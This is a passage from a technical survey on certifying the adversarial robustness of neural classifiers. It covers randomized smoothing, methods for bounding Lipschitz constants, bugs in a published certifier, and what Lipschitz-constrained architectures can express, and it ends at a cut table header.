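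Their procedure also replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, as if all the other votes went to a single rival class. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, the formula for several classes gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5, but the simplified version certifies nothing because p_A is below 1/2. Estimating every class separately requires a stricter confidence level for each estimate. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, loosen this requirement by merging unlikely classes, which typically leaves three to five groups to estimate.

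### Uniform noise and a constant that cannot be improved

Uniform noise gives certificates for ℓ1 perturbations. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, restate a result of Lee and colleagues (2019) for noise that is uniform between −λ and λ in each coordinate. The noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If one coordinate of x moves by t, the new cube does not cover a fraction t/(2λ) of the old one, so the score p can change by at most that fraction. If several coordinates move, p changes by at most the sum of their separate fractions. Therefore p is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in the ℓ1 norm, and the two-class radius is 2λ(p − 1/2).

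This radius is tight for the class when the input space is unbounded. For λ = 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.8. Moving one coordinate by 0.8 leaves 40% of the old cube behind and adds a new part of equal size. If the base classifier returns A on the part left behind and on five sixths of the overlap, and B on the new part, then p falls from 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 to 0.5.

Levine and Feizi replace additive noise with what they call splitting noise. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and λ of at least 1/2, the method works as follows:

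1. Draw a threshold for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If the threshold is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 in two. Replace the pixel with the midpoint of the part that contains it.
3. If the threshold is 1 or more, replace the pixel with 0.5, which hides its original value.

Two images give different results only if some threshold falls between their values for the same pixel. For a pixel that changes by t, the probability of this is at most t/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all pixels gives the Lipschitz constant 1/(2λ) again, and the sum is a valid bound even if the thresholds depend on each other.

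No Lipschitz constant smaller than 1/(2λ) is valid for every base classifier. One example has λ = 2 and a base classifier that returns A only when the replacement for the first pixel is above 0.5. For an all-black image, p is 0. Changing the first pixel to 1 moves the image an ℓ1 distance of 1 and raises p to 1/4, the probability that the pixel's threshold is below 1. This rate of change is exactly 1/(2λ).

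However, the certified radius need not be tight. Levine and Feizi consider the case where all pixels share the same threshold. With λ = 2, the threshold is above 1 in three quarters of the draws, and the base classifier then receives the same uniformly grey image whatever the input. If p = 0.9 at some input, the base classifier must label the grey image A, since p could otherwise be at most 1/4. Therefore p is at least 3/4 at every input, and the prediction never changes. The certificate gives an ℓ1 radius of 4 · 0.4 = 1.6, while the true radius is infinite for every base classifier consistent with p = 0.9.

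A Lipschitz constant is the smallest valid one if the score changes at that rate between some pair of inputs. A tight radius also requires some score to fall at that rate all the way from p to 1/2. In this example the score can change by at most 1/4, so it cannot fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

The plain Lipschitz constant for Gaussian smoothing has the same weakness. A half-space's smoothed score has a slope of 0.80 at p = 1/2, so no smaller constant is valid. But its slope at p = 0.9 is less than half that, and no smoothed score can fall from 0.9 to 0.5 within a distance of 0.50.

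Levine and Feizi avoid the shared grey image in practice by giving each pixel a different fixed offset. A single random number then determines all the thresholds. Since image files allow only a limited number of pixel values, the method can check every distinct outcome and compute p exactly. On CIFAR-10, it certified 36.5% of test images at an ℓ1 radius of 4, compared with 27.1% for additive uniform noise. At the highest noise level, certifying an image took 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44. The increase in certified images came partly from exact votes and partly from noisy images that the base network could classify more easily, so it doesn't measure how tight either certificate is.

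### Adding the gradient

A certificate that is tight for the class can still improve if it uses more information about the model. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) adds the gradient of the smoothed score at the input. A half-space with a given p always has the largest gradient that the slope limit allows, so a smaller gradient rules out every half-space with that p.

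With both p and the gradient fixed, the worst base classifier returns A inside a slab between two parallel boundaries. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the gradient's length is at most 0.35. At that length, the slab becomes a half-space and the radius is 0.64, as before. The radius is 0.71 if the gradient is half as long and 0.82 if it is zero. Knowing the gradient can therefore increase this radius by at most 28%, and never reduces it.

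Estimating the whole gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, so Mohapatra and colleagues estimate only its length, which is all the ℓ2 certificate needs. Using 200,000 copies per image, they found that certified accuracy improved only marginally for ℓ2 perturbations, but much more for ℓ1 perturbations and for ℓ2 perturbations restricted to the red channel. They attribute the small general ℓ2 gain to the existing radii already being near-optimal. Tightness for the class of classifiers doesn't establish this for trained networks, which could in principle have short gradients and much larger radii.

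The derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed function at a single point determine the function everywhere, so a certificate that used all of them could in theory find the exact region where p stays above 1/2. Nobody can estimate them all from samples, but the result shows that the half-space worst case limits only certificates that use class probabilities alone.

### Adding the smoothness of the base classifier

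A half-space base classifier jumps from one class to the other at its boundary. Delattre and colleagues rule out this jump by assuming that the base classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant K. The smoothed score is the average of this score over the noise. In the worst case, the base score is a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/K.

For σ = 0.5, an average score of 0.9 and K = 1, their equations for the ramp give a radius of about 0.74 instead of 0.64. The gain depends on how wide the ramp is compared with the noise. Delattre and colleagues estimated K at 4.8 for a LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, trained with noise of σ = 0.5. With that K and smoothing noise of the same size, the radius rises only from 0.641 to 0.645. They estimated K at 19 for a conventional ResNet-110 trained with the same noise, so its gain would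 be even smaller.

They therefore smoothed the LiResNet with much weaker noise, σ = 0.12. At an average score of 0.9, the radius rises by about 12%, from 0.154 to 0.172. The larger radii brought the estimated certified accuracy closer to the accuracy that remained under attack. However, they found K by searching for steep slopes near each image, and a search can miss the steepest one, so the new radii are only approximate. A proven upper bound on K would make them valid, but finding one brings back the problem that smoothing was meant to avoid.

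### Perturbations limited per pixel

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel, which is an ℓ∞ constraint. If each of d coordinates changes by at most r, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most r√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. The ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0116, or 3/255. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the same ℓ2 radius would guarantee only about 0.4/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit colour value.

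The conversion is also tight for the class, because if the base classifier is a half-space whose boundary is equally sensitive to every coordinate, changing each coordinate by R/√d in the right direction reaches the boundary.

To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, we need an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to return the top class on about 99.975% of noisy copies. At 90%, σ would have to be about 1.36, which is more than the range of pixel values and would hide much of the image. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers without an attack fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

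Changing the shape of the noise does not remove the problem. Mohapatra et al. summarize three results from 2020, by Yang et al., Blum et al., and Kumar et al., which together show that smoothing certificates based only on class probabilities cannot combine high accuracy with a large ℓ∞ radius in high dimensions. The achievable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Adding pixels need not reduce the ℓ∞ radius if they only show the same picture in finer detail. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images remain recognizable under stronger noise. If we enlarge a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel in a 4 × 4 block, averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much noise. Since √d also grows by a factor of four, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The limit is most severe when the extra coordinates carry independent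 detail that noise would destroy.

Mohapatra and colleagues argue that certificates using derivatives can escape these limits, since in principle they can recover the exact safe region. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the certificate needs the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and the number of samples required to estimate that norm grows in proportion to d. So far the practical gain is small. Even with 4 million noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, the certificate improved only slightly on dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d. A better certificate would help only where the smoothed classifier is more robust than can be proved from its class probabilities.

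## How much is lost in computing the Lipschitz constant?

Without randomized smoothing, a certificate requires an upper bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant, and overestimating that constant by a factor of ten shrinks the certified radius by the same factor.

### Multiplying the layers

If one function stretches distances by at most a factor a and the next by at most b, applying both stretches them by at most ab. A feedforward network alternates linear layers with activation functions, so we can bound its constant by multiplying the constants of these parts. For ℓ2 distances, the constant of a linear layer with weight matrix M is ‖M‖, the largest singular value of M, which is the greatest factor by which M lengthens any vector. ReLU has constant 1, so a ReLU network with K linear layers satisfies

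L ≤ ‖M_K‖ · … · ‖M₂‖ · ‖M₁‖.

Other activation functions need their own factors. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid, but Luo and colleagues prove that the constant is 1/4. With ten sigmoid layers, this difference alone makes the bound about a million times too large.

To see when the product is exact for a ReLU network, consider an input where no unit is exactly at its kink. Close to that input the network is linear, and its matrix is

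M_K · D_{K−1} · … · D₁ · M₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Each weight matrix has a direction that it stretches most, and it turns this direction into some output direction. The product is exact if, at some input, the output direction of each layer involves only active units and is also the direction that the next layer stretches most.

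For example, suppose every layer doubles the first coordinate, leaves the others unchanged and has no bias. At an input with a positive first coordinate, K layers stretch that coordinate by 2^K, which is also the product of the layers' norms.

### A network that computes |x|

The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a network with two hidden units can compute it. The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second adds the two units. Each layer has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, but |x| has Lipschitz constant 1.

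The first layer maps a step of length 1 in x to (1, −1), which has length √2. ReLU then switches off one of the units, which reduces the length to 1. The second layer would stretch a step in the direction (1, 1) by √2, but only one unit is active. The layer leaves the length of that unit's step unchanged, so neither layer's factor of √2 appears in the output.

We can rescale each hidden unit without changing the function by multiplying its incoming weight by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number, but this never brings the product of the norms below 2. A network that must keep this product at 1 therefore cannot contain this block.

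If we put ten such blocks in sequence, the output is still |x| and the true constant is still 1, but the layer product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Merging the last layer of each block with the first layer of the next doesn't change this product. If we subtract 1 from the output and use the result as a score, the margin at x = 3 is 2 and the decision boundary is at distance 2. The true constant gives a radius of exactly 2, while the layer product gives about 0.002.

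### How large the loss is in practice

Scaman and Virmaux estimate the loss for wide networks in which each layer stretches one random direction far more than any other. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular because the positive and negative terms of their inner product mostly cancel. ReLU can reduce this cancellation by switching off the units with negative terms, but even then only about 1/π of the stretch carries over from one layer to the next. With five linear layers and four activation layers between them, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

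Scaman and Virmaux also trained networks with 20 units per layer on a task with two input dimensions. With so few dimensions, a grid search approximates the true constant well.

| Layers | Layer product | Steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The bound is about as loose for the ten-layer network as for the ten |x| blocks, although nobody designed the network to make the bound loose. Their improved method, SeqLip, considers which units can be active between each pair of consecutive layers. It lowered the bound for this network to 2,463, still 144 times the steepest slope. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, the layer product was 36 million and an approximate version of SeqLip gave 5.5 million. They could not tell how close either number was to the true Lipschitz constant.

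### Why exact computation is hard

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its hidden units, the gradient at any input is the sum of the active units' weight vectors. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every set of active units occurs at some input, so computing the constant requires finding the subset of vectors with the longest sum. With 100 units, there are about 10³⁰ subsets.

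Scaman and Virmaux prove that this problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the constant of every such network in polynomial time, even if the networks have only one hidden layer.

Exact methods exist, but their running time can grow exponentially. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) cites one by Jordan and Dimakis (2020), who express the problem for ReLU networks as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Xu and Sivaranjani also tested SeqLip, which searches through the on-off patterns of the units. It took less than three seconds on networks with 10 units per layer but did not finish within ten minutes on networks with 20.

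### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the Lipschitz constant without listing the on-off patterns. It does this by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices that software can solve reliably at moderately large sizes.

If the input to a ReLU unit changes by v between two network inputs, the unit's output changes by some amount z between 0 and v, so z(z − v) ≤ 0. The program finds the smallest L for which a weighted sum of these inequalities proves that the network's output changes by at most L times the change in its input.

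For the |x| network, suppose the input changes by d and the outputs of the two hidden units change by a and b. The inequalities are a(a − d) ≤ 0 and b(b + d) ≤ 0. Giving each a weight of 2 leads to the identity

d² − (a + b)² = (d − a + b)² − 2 · [a(a − d) + b(b + d)].

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so the change in the output, a + b, is never larger in size than d. This proves that the exact constant is L = 1. Repeating the argument for each of the ten blocks replaces the bound of 1,024 with 1.

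Semidefinite bounds can still be too large, because they use the weights of the network but not its biases. Consider

ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1),

which is 0 up to x = 0, rises at slope 1 until x = 1 and then falls at slope 1. Its constant is 1, the layer product is √2 · √5, or about 3.16, and the semidefinite bound is 2. The network ReLU(x − 1) − 2 · ReLU(x) has the same weights but different biases, and its slope is −2 between 0 and 1. No bound computed from the weights alone can therefore be smaller than 2. It is tight for the class of networks with these weights, but not exact for the first network.

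### Local bounds

A local bound needs to hold only within a given ball of inputs, so it can use the biases. In the first network above, both units are active throughout the interval from 2.5 to 3.5. The slope there is exactly −1, so a local bound can equal the true local Lipschitz constant of 1.

Xu and Sivaranjani combine this idea with semidefinite programs:

1. Multiply the length of each first-layer unit's weight vector by the radius of the ball. This shows how far the unit's input can move.
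2. Narrow the range of slopes for each unit. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if its input stays positive throughout the ball, and 0 if it stays negative.
3. Solve a small semidefinite program for the layer, and store the result in a matrix that summarizes all the layers so far.
4. Use this matrix to bound the inputs to the next layer, and repeat.

LipSDP solves one large program for the whole network. Solving one layer at a time instead makes the running time grow only in proportion to depth, but the method has to fix its weights for each layer before it reaches the later ones. The accurate version chooses a separate weight for every unit, the fast version uses one weight per layer, and the closed-form version replaces the semidefinite programs with a formula.

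They compared these versions with LipSDP and with ECLipsE, their own earlier layer-by-layer method, on randomly generated networks with five inputs. The local bounds apply to a ball of radius 1, while the others apply everywhere.

| Method | 20 layers of 40 units | 60 layers of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 5,187 | 4.9 trillion |
| LipSDP | 3.2 (51 s) | 5,743 (962 s) |
| ECLipsE | 10.6 (23 s) | 12,623 (550 s) |
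| Local, accurate | 0.17 (32 s) | 6,496 (1,109 s) |
| Local, fast | 9.8 (18 s) | 13,917 (277 s) |
| Local, closed form | 42.8 (0.3 s) | 2.2 million (2 s) |

To run LipSDP on the larger networks, they had to split each network into ten-layer pieces and multiply the resulting bounds. The accurate local bound was smaller than LipSDP's for 15 of the 20 large networks. For 12 of these 15 it was more than 700 times smaller, and in one case about 13 trillion times smaller. For the remaining five of the 20, LipSDP gave the smaller bound even though its bound covers all inputs. Local information evidently helps a great deal when the network is nearly flat within the ball, but otherwise it may not make up for the accuracy lost by solving the layers separately.

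Smaller balls make local bounds much tighter. For a random 30-layer network, the layer product was 31 billion. The accurate local bound was about 85,000 for a ball of radius 1/5 and 0.009 for radius 1/25. At radius 1/3,125 it was 0.0015, equal to the length of the gradient at the centre. The true constant within the ball cannot be lower than that length, so the bound was essentially exact.

But a certificate from a local bound cannot extend beyond the ball, so a very small ball is no use either. Xu and Sivaranjani tried eight ball sizes for each of 20 images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and kept the largest certified radius for each image. The network had three hidden layers, and its training penalized steep gradients. The average radius was 0.0122, which is 6.1 times the 0.0020 average from the layer product.

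Most of the gain had little to do with local information. At a ball radius of 1/2, the bound was 59.96 for all 20 images, so it hardly depended on where the ball was, yet it was 3.9 times smaller than the layer product of 236. Shrinking the ball reduced the bound by a further factor of about 1.6. The certificates were probably still far too small, because a standard attack with radius 0.5, about 40 times the average certified radius, had a failure rate of only 4.25% on the test set.

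### When the computed constant is too small

Overestimating the constant only shrinks the certified ball, but underestimating it can make the certificate false, because the ball may then contain inputs with a different prediction.

Even computing the norm of a single layer can cause this problem. The usual method, power iteration, starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM and rescales it. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most, and the method returns the factor by which M stretches the vector. M can't stretch any vector by more than ‖M‖, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low or at best exact. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that M stretches most, the method may never find that direction.

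Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. It then takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the largest singular value. Taking the 2ⁿ-th root undoes the repeated squaring and gives an upper bound on ‖M‖.

For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, starting power iteration with equal amounts of both directions gives:

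| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.00002 |

The errors multiply across layers. If ten layers each have this matrix and we stop power iteration after five steps, the product of the estimated norms is about 0.90 instead of 1, and the radius computed from it is 11% too large. This radius is unsafe if the product would otherwise be exact.

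### Flaws in a published certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the software that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021 for training and certifying networks with layer products. They found three ways to make it certify predictions that were not robust.

One flaw was in the power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code rescaled the vector by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹. With very small weights, this length could be far below 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrank at every step instead of returning to length 1, and the estimated norm shrank with it.

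Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary MNIST network that had 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the software's estimate became very small. The software then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within this radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

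The code also mishandled ties. When comparing the top score with the others, it left out every class with that score instead of only the predicted class. If all scores were equal, no classes were left to compare, so the software certified the prediction at any radius, even though the input was on the decision boundary. An attacker who knew the weights could search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for networks trained on three image datasets.

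The remaining flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with limited precision. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the software rounded the computed Lipschitz constants to zero and certified every prediction at every radius.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier uses Gram iteration to compute an upper bound on each layer's norm, multiplies these bounds, and uses a separate constant for each pair of classes. It calculates with exact fractions, and when it shortens a number to save time, it adds a bound on the resulting error.

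They tested it on networks that they had trained with Leino and colleagues' method, which uses the layer product during training.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Certified robust accuracy | Estimate from the original software | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

Once the constants are available, certifying a prediction takes about 8 milliseconds. The results are close to those of the original software, so its flaws made little difference on these networks, though they matter when someone chooses weights or inputs to exploit them.

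The MNIST result also shows that the layer product isn't always a poor bound. Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of predictions on the test images, counting wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Their attacks changed enough predictions to show that at most 97.46% could be robust. The layer product and all other sources of slack together therefore left at most 1.72% of predictions robust but uncertified at this radius. Training had produced a network for which the bound was good enough, unlike the networks in the earlier comparisons.

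### Exact bounds leave no room for error

Numerical mistakes can go unnoticed when a bound is loose. In the score built from ten |x| blocks, the certified radius at x = 3 is about 0.002, while the true distance is 2. The certificate would still be valid even if we underestimated the layer product by a factor of 1,000.

When the bound is exact, even a small underestimate of the Lipschitz constant makes the certificate false. In the linear example from the first section, the margin and the ℓ2 constant are both 5, and the certified radius of 1 is exact. If a program returns 4.99 for the constant, the certified radius becomes 1.002. A perturbation of length 1.001 in the steepest direction is then inside the certified radius but still changes the prediction.

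Better methods of computing the constant therefore need more careful arithmetic. Semidefinite solvers are a particular concern because limited precision can make them return a solution that violates the constraints the proof relies on. Xu and Sivaranjani check the constraints after solving each layer and switch to a simpler version of their method if the check fails.

The network's calculations also contain rounding errors. Tobler and colleagues' proof is for a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. If rounding makes the margin look larger than it is, the certified radius can be too large even when the Lipschitz constant is correct.

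We can account for these errors by subtracting a proven bound on the margin's rounding error from the margin and adding a proven bound on the constant's rounding error to the constant. In the linear example, allowing for an error of 0.01 in each gives a radius of 4.99/5.01, or about 0.996. This reduces the radius by only 0.4%, but we must prove that neither error exceeds 0.01.

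## Can Lipschitz-constrained networks represent the functions for which the bound is tight?

One way to avoid a large product of layer norms is to require every layer to have norm at most 1. With two classes, the certificate is then exact only if the score falls at rate 1 all the way to the decision boundary, as a signed distance function does. Constraining the layers can make such scores impossible to compute.

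Neither ReLU nor the Lipschitz constraint alone causes this problem. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (Eckstein, 2020) proves that networks with one hidden layer and a true Lipschitz constant of at most L can approximate any scalar L-Lipschitz function on a bounded set. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon et al., 2022) gives a similar result for deep ReLU networks. However, the true constant is hard to compute, so the challenge is to approximate these functions while also keeping the layer-by-layer bound at 1.

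### Why constrained ReLU layers cannot compute |x|

The two-unit ReLU network for |x| in the previous section had an ℓ2 layer product of 2. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) proves that no ReLU network of any size can compute |x| exactly if all its layers have ℓ2 norm at most 1.

Backpropagation starts with the last layer's weight vector, which has length at most 1, and works back to the input. No earlier weight matrix can lengthen the gradient, and each ReLU sets the entries of inactive units to zero. The gradient reaches the input with length 1 only if no step shortens it, so every unit that receives a nonzero gradient entry must be active.

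In a network with one hidden layer, let unit i have incoming weight vᵢ and outgoing weight wᵢ, where the squares of the vᵢ add up to at most 1, and so do the squares of the wᵢ. The slope of the output is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the active units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum equals 1 only if wᵢ = vᵢ for every active unit and the other units have zero weights. The slope at any other input is then a sum of squares, which cannot be negative, so a network with slope 1 at one input cannot have slope −1 at another.

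Neumayer and colleagues extend this result to deeper networks and most other norms. A ReLU network with constrained layers has at most one linear piece on which the gradient has norm 1, so it cannot represent |x|, which has two.

ReLU networks whose linear layers have ℓ∞ norm 1 cannot even approximate |x|. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* proves this with a quantity called intrinsic variability, which adds the total change in a function's slope to the sizes of its slopes at the far left and far right. A straight line of slope 1 has variability 2, and neither ReLU nor a linear layer of ℓ∞ norm 1 can raise the variability above the largest variability among its inputs. |x| has variability 4, because its slope changes by 2 and each end contributes 1. Any ReLU network that computes |x| must therefore have layers whose ℓ∞ norms multiply to at least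 2. If the product is 1, the steepest V shape the network can compute is |x|/2.

More corners make the bound looser. A zigzag with slopes 1 and −1 and n corners has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, but a network that represents it needs a product of layer norms of at least n + 1. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) describes a related limit in approximation theory. When the product of the norms is capped at a fixed value, an earlier error bound for ReLU networks does not shrink as the network grows.

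*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* extends its result to ℓ2 by assuming that a matrix's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is false, since a column with entries 1 and −1 has ℓ2 norm √2 and ℓ∞ norm 1. In ℓ2, a very deep ReLU network can in fact approximate |x| on a bounded interval. The network starts with the points (x, 0) in the plane and gradually folds the half with negative x onto the other half. Each of its n layers rotates the plane and applies one ReLU that switches off only for negative x. This turns the negative half by 180°/n and shortens it by a factor of cos(180°/n). The output is x for positive x and cos(180°/n)ⁿ · |x| for negative x. The factor cos(180°/n)ⁿ is about 0.61 for 10 layers and 0.95 for 100, so the approximation improves slowly and never becomes exact.

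### Sorting the units

The gradient keeps its full length if the activation rearranges values instead of removing them. Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and outputs the larger and the smaller value of each pair.

To compute |x|, we feed x/√2 and −x/√2 into a MaxMin pair, which outputs |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer subtracts the second output from the first and divides the result by √2. Both layers have ℓ2 norm 1, so the product of the layer norms equals the true Lipschitz constant of |x|, which is 1.

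Anil and colleagues also tested whether networks with constrained ℓ2 norms can learn a cone in many dimensions. They chose pairs of distributions whose order-1 Wasserstein distance is 1 and for which the extremal function is a cone. They trained each network to maximize the difference between its expected outputs under the two distributions. The largest possible difference is 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
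|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The density theorem shows that GroupSort networks with groups of two can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set, for any ℓp distance between inputs. Each row of the first weight matrix must have dual norm at most 1. The absolute values in each row of later matrices must add up to at most 1, which is an ℓ∞ constraint.

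The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which states that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions. First, for any two inputs and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, the family must contain a function that takes those values at those inputs. A linear function can do this. Second, the family must contain the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members. A network can compute both by placing the two member networks side by side and sorting their outputs.

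Placing networks side by side can increase the ℓ2 norm, though it doesn't increase the row sums. For example, the matrix that makes two copies of x has ℓ2 norm √2. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if all their layers have ℓ2 norm at most 1. The theorem does allow ℓ2 distances between inputs, so it covers two-class ℓ2 certificates if the later layers use the ℓ∞ constraint. Brau and colleagues caution in their tutorial that the theorem does not transfer immediately to ℓ2 certificates, which is right for networks with ℓ2 constraints on every layer.

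### ReLU with a skip connection

ReLU can also work if each layer adds a correction to its input, as in a residual network. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τ · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

The layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Near almost every input, its matrix is I − τWᵀDW, where D marks the active units, and the eigenvalues of this matrix lie between −1 and 1. Bounding the layer's two terms separately gives the weaker bound of 3.

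With W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, this layer is x + 2 · ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The skip connection gives a slope of 1 when the unit is inactive, and the ReLU term changes the slope to −1 when the unit is active.

Murari and colleagues prove that residual networks of this kind can approximate every scalar function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 on a compact (closed and bounded) set, if their width and depth are unlimited. However, the theorem only requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz and doesn't limit the norm of the first matrix, which maps the input to the hidden units. If that matrix computes n nearly identical linear functions, its norm is close to √n, and a certificate based on the layer product is too small by about that factor.

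Murari and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover the usual versions of these networks, which limit the first matrix to norm 1. Brau and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that residual connections are sufficient for expressivity, but they leave out its condition on the first matrix.

A second theorem closes this gap with a new architecture that has explicit limits on every layer and only d + 3 hidden units per layer for d inputs. To compute a maximum of linear functions, the network stores the input and the largest value so far. At each step, it computes one more linear function from the stored input and updates the maximum. Another unit lets the network take the maximum of several minima, which is enough to represent any continuous piecewise linear function.

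Computing new values from the copy can increase the ℓ2 length of a change in the hidden units. The proof therefore uses a mixed norm, the maximum of the absolute changes in the three extra units and the ℓ2 length of the change in the copy. Every layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1 in this norm. The architecture can represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function exactly while its computable bound stays at 1, though the number of layers grows with the number of pieces.

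### Several outputs

Such approximation theorems also hold for vector-valued functions in ℓ∞. A vector-valued function is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ exactly when each of its components is, so we can use one scalar network per component. Anil and colleagues noted this result in 2019. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that such theorems exist only for scalar functions and that the vector-valued case is unknown, but this is too broad because the ℓ∞ case is known.

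For ℓ2, it appears to be open whether networks with a layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound of 1 can approximate every vector-valued 1-Lipschitz function. Murari and colleagues can approximate any such function, but the approximating network may have a Lipschitz constant above 1, and they leave enforcing the limit to future work. ReLU networks whose true constant is at most 1 can also approximate these functions. We can construct such a network by smoothing the function slightly, interpolating it linearly on a fine regular grid and scaling the result down by a tiny amount.

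We can get tight certificates for several classes without that result, but we need a separate scalar network for each class. Each network approximates the signed distance to the boundary of its class's region. If an input is at distance d from the decision boundary, the exact signed distances are d for its own class and −d for the nearest other class. Each score has Lipschitz constant 1, so their difference has constant at most 2, and dividing the gap of 2d by 2 gives a certified radius of d. If every network is accurate to within e, the certified radius is at least d − e.

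### Corners and curved level sets

ReLU and MaxMin networks are piecewise linear, but a signed distance function is often curved. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) shows that this restricts ℓ2 certificates even when we know the exact Lipschitz constant. The inputs whose certified radius is exactly ε form a level set of the margin. This level set has flat sides if the score is piecewise linear, but the inputs at ℓ2 distance exactly ε from the decision boundary can form a curve.

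For example, let class B be the part of the plane where neither coordinate is positive, and let class A be the rest. The score max(x₁, x₂) has this decision boundary and an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. At (1, −1), the certified radius and the true distance are both 1. At (1, 1), the certified radius is still 1, but the nearest point of B is the origin, at distance √2.

For ε = 1, the certificate does not certify any input in the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), but only the inputs in the quarter-disc around the origin are within distance 1 of class B. The other 21% of the square is robust but uncertified. This share grows as more perpendicular boundaries meet at the corner. With d boundaries, the square becomes a d-dimensional cube with sides of length ε.

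| Dimensions | Share of the cube that is robust but uncertified | Largest true distance in the cube |
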